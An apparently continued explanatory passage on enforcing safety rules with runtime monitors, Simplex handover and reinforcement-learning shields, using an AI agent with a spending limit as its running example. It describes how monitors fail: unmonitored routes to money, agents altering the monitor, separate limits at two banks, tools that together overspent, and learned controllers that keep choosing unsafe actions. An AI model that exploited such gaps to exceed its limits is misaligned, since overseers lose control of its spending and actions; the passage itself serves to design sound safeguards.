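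Many of these rules are undecidable before the run. For example, a rule might forbid a program from ever writing to the first 512 cells of its memory, which stand for the part of a disk that starts the computer. No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will obey this rule, but a monitor can wait until the program is about to write to one of those cells and then intervene.

Suppose a program simulates another program $M$ and orders a forbidden payment if $M$ halts. No checker can correctly determine in advance whether every program of this form will order the payment, but a monitor can let the simulation run and block the payment if it is ordered. If no order has come after ten years, the owner still won't know whether $M$ halts, but the payment won't go through even if it does.

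| Rule | Decidable for every program before the run? | Enforceable by a monitor? |
|---|---|---|
| The routine sends no payment in its first 1,000 steps | Yes | Yes |
| Total spending never goes above $10,000 | No | Yes |
| The routine pays every invoice within thirty days | No | No, because time can't be stopped |
| The routine eventually pays every valid invoice | No | No, because no finite log breaks the rule |
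| Payments reveal nothing about salaries | No | No, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise |

Hamlen and colleagues also considered tools that rewrite a program before it runs. The new version must obey the rule, and it must behave like the original if the original already obeyed. Rewriting can enforce some rules that monitoring can't, such as a rule that a program must behave as if a certain secret file did not exist. To enforce this rule, a monitor would have to compare the run with one in which the file was missing. A rewriting tool can change the directory-listing command to leave out the file. The owner could similarly protect salaries by giving the routine no access to the payroll.

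### The spending limit as a monitor

Suppose the payment check holds the only key to the firm's bank account. Refusing an order takes it no more work after 906 million tests of Pólya's pattern than on the first day. It also needs no more memory as the run gets longer, because the total never exceeds a million cents and so always fits in 20 bits.

The monitor must handle orders one at a time. If two $6,000 orders arrive at the same moment and the monitor compares both with a total of zero before adding either, it will approve both and the firm will spend $12,000. The comparison and the addition must therefore form one indivisible operation, as Lamport assumed for his buffer.

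More generally, stopping an act in time requires three things:

- **Every relevant act passes through the monitor.** Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep". Money can also leave the firm through a card number saved on a supplier's website. The program must not be able to change the monitor or its records either.
- **The monitor can recognise the forbidden act before it takes effect.** Discovering an overspend in next month's bank statement doesn't prevent it.
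- **Blocking the act is itself safe.** If a monitor can only end a program, for example, it can't enforce a rule that the program must never end.

The spending limit meets all three conditions if there is no other way to reach the money. A refused payment may lead to a late fee, but the monitor can count that fee as spending only if the fee also needs the monitor's approval. If a supplier can charge the account directly, the first condition fails.

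Monitors that only end runs are also easy to combine. The owner could add one that ends the run before the routine pays the same invoice twice, and the spending limit would still hold. Schneider explains that ruling out further runs never breaks a safety property. By contrast, the drafting tool and the sending tool each added something the agent could do, and together they overspent, although each was harmless alone.

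### Harm that comes months later

In an example from Hamlen and colleagues, a service lends a resource to programs and can't take it back. We can think of it as a printer. When a program announces that it has finished, the service lends the printer to another program. If the first program then prints again, both are using it at once, and the service can no longer prevent that.

The monitor would have to block the announcement whenever the program was going to print again. To do that, it would have to predict the rest of the run, which is as hard as the halting problem. Hamlen and colleagues conclude that earlier work had overestimated what monitors can do, because it counted a rule as enforceable even if the monitor detected the violation too late to prevent it.

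The same thing can happen outside the computer. Suppose the agent emails a program to a supplier, whose computer will run it and charge the firm $12,000 if it ever halts. Sending the email costs nothing, and the firm's monitor cannot control what happens afterwards. To block exactly the emails that lead to a charge, the monitor would have to solve the halting problem for every program the agent might send.

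Most delayed harm depends on things that are hard to predict for reasons other than long computation. If the agent cancels the firm's fire insurance in March and the warehouse burns down in September, the cancellation will have been a disaster. But in March it looks like a sensible way to save money, and it may even be one if the agent is about to buy a better policy. A monitor for the rule "never cause a loss above $10,000" would need to predict fires, prices and other people's decisions. The owner still has to predict the effects of acting on the routine's result, even though she no longer has to predict the result itself.

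She can avoid this by choosing a rule about the act instead of its consequences, such as "never cancel an insurance policy without my approval". A monitor can easily enforce that rule, but the rule will also delay some harmless cancellations, and this approach covers only the kinds of act that somebody thought to list. A list long enough to exclude every possible loss might leave the agent with no permitted actions.

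### Acts that are harmful only together

A monitor can stop a series of acts that is unsafe only in combination, if it keeps the right records. Schneider gives the example of a program that may read files and may send messages, but may not send a message after reading a file. The monitor needs to record only whether the program has read a file, and it blocks any message after that. In the same way, the running total lets a monitor catch two payments of $6,000 that would each be allowed alone.

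This works only if one record covers the whole series. If the firm has accounts at two banks and a separate monitor at each allows up to $10,000, the agent can spend $20,000 unless the monitors share one total.

Sometimes nobody can keep that record. During the Flash Crash of 2010, a large sale for a fund-management company set off a chain of reactions among trading programs at different firms. No software bug caused the crash. A monitor at one firm could have checked only that firm's trades, but the danger came from how all the programs reacted to each other.

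The monitor must also intervene while it can still prevent the harm. If the agent orders a custom-built machine in January and the bill arrives in June, refusing to pay in June keeps spending under the limit but breaks the firm's contract. To enforce a rule against breaking contracts, the monitor would have to set the money aside in January, before the agent places the order.

### Handing over to something simpler

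Ending the run is the wrong response when the program is controlling an aeroplane in flight. It can also be wrong during a transfer between two accounts, if the program has taken money out of one and not yet paid it into the other. In such cases the monitor needs a safe alternative.

The computer scientist Lui Sha described a solution called the Simplex architecture in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes it as a way of combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one:

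1. The fast program may rearrange the items in a list, but the surrounding software prevents it from adding, deleting or changing any.
2. When it finishes, a simple check goes through the list once to confirm that the items are in order.
3. If they aren't, or if the fast program hasn't finished when a timer runs out, the slow program sorts the list.

The result is always correct, whatever the fast program does. For the slow program, the firm could use its old practice of paying invoices in the order they arrive. If the learned routine proposes a schedule that fails a check, or takes too long to propose one, the agent goes back to that practice.

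Sorting is an easy case because a wrong answer does no harm until somebody uses it. A machine's controller has to act continuously, and there may be no way to tell whether a particular command is correct. Sha's solution is to check whether each command would leave the machine in a state from which the simple controller could keep it safe, and to reject any command that might not.

Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides about Sha's 2001 paper, explains how engineers find this range. Let $x$ be the machine's state, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum. They look for an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in the space of possible states, of the form

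$$E=\{x : x^{\mathsf T}Px\le 1\},$$

where the matrix $P$ sets its shape. All of $E$ must lie within the machine's permitted limits, and if the simple controller takes over anywhere in $E$, the machine must stay in $E$ and settle down. Engineers choose the largest such ellipsoid they can find, to leave the complex controller as much freedom as possible.

The handover must happen before the machine reaches the permitted limits, just as a driver must brake well before a wall to avoid hitting it. If it happens in time, the machine stays in $E$, because at each step either the complex controller's command keeps it there or the simple controller does. This holds even if the complex controller is a neural network that nobody understands.

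This still requires a good model of the machine. Foo notes that engineers usually have no precise model of a chemical process, so they may have to find the safe range by experiment. The guarantee is then only as good as those experiments. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller, and that the simple controller must always run on time.

Sha's main practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller uses sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle. This shows that aircraft makers considered the design practical, but Sha gives no figures on how often the secondary controller had to take over or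 how well it performed.

Foo describes a smaller demonstration called Telelab, in which people could send new control software over the internet to a real pendulum that had to be kept upright, and could deliberately include bugs in the software. When control of the pendulum got worse, the system took over again before the pendulum fell.

### Shields for learned controllers

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. They placed a monitor called a shield between the program and its surroundings. The shield either gives the program a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. It works both during and after training.

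One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the inlet valve is open. To reduce wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. A learning program controls the valve and tries to save energy.

A monitor that waited until the tank was nearly full would act too late. Once the valve opens, it must stay open for three seconds, so if it opens at 94 litres, the tank could reach 100 litres before the valve can close. The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, enough to last the three seconds that the valve must stay closed once it shuts.

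Nobody has to work out these numbers by hand. Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the surroundings try to force a violation and the controller tries to avoid one. An algorithm finds the set $W$ of all states from which the controller can avoid a violation for ever. If $g$ is the current state of the game, $l$ is the latest observation and $\delta$ gives the next state, the shield allows the actions

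$$\{a : \delta(g,l,a)\in W\}.$$

The game for the water tank has 602 states. Because this number is finite, the algorithm always finishes, even if the learning program is far too complicated to analyse. The shield also interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if the surroundings, within the limits of the model, could then force a violation whatever the controller did.

The shield in such a system must stay in place after training. If the shield replaced unsafe actions during training and the program received the reward for the safe replacements, the program had no reason to stop choosing unsafe ones. Penalising the program for unsafe choices helps, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that it may still have learned to make some of them.

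The guarantee also depends on the model of the surroundings. If a leak lets out 2 litres per second instead of 1, a tank with 4 litres will be empty after two seconds, before the valve is allowed to open. The model may be rough, but it must include everything that can happen.

Researchers have recently tried to make shields less dependent on a fixed model. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) proposes shields that adapt, based on safety proofs with adjustable parameters. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines shielding with learning the model, a Markov decision process (MDP) that gives the probability of each next state after each action. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) addresses guarantees that limit the probability of a violation instead of ruling violations out.

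A model learned from observation has the same limits as testing. If the valve has closed on command in all 3,000 trials, it could still stick as often as once in every 1,000 attempts, by the $3/n$ rule. A shield designed for a valve that never sticks could let the tank overflow, but one designed for a valve that might stick open permanently could never let it open.
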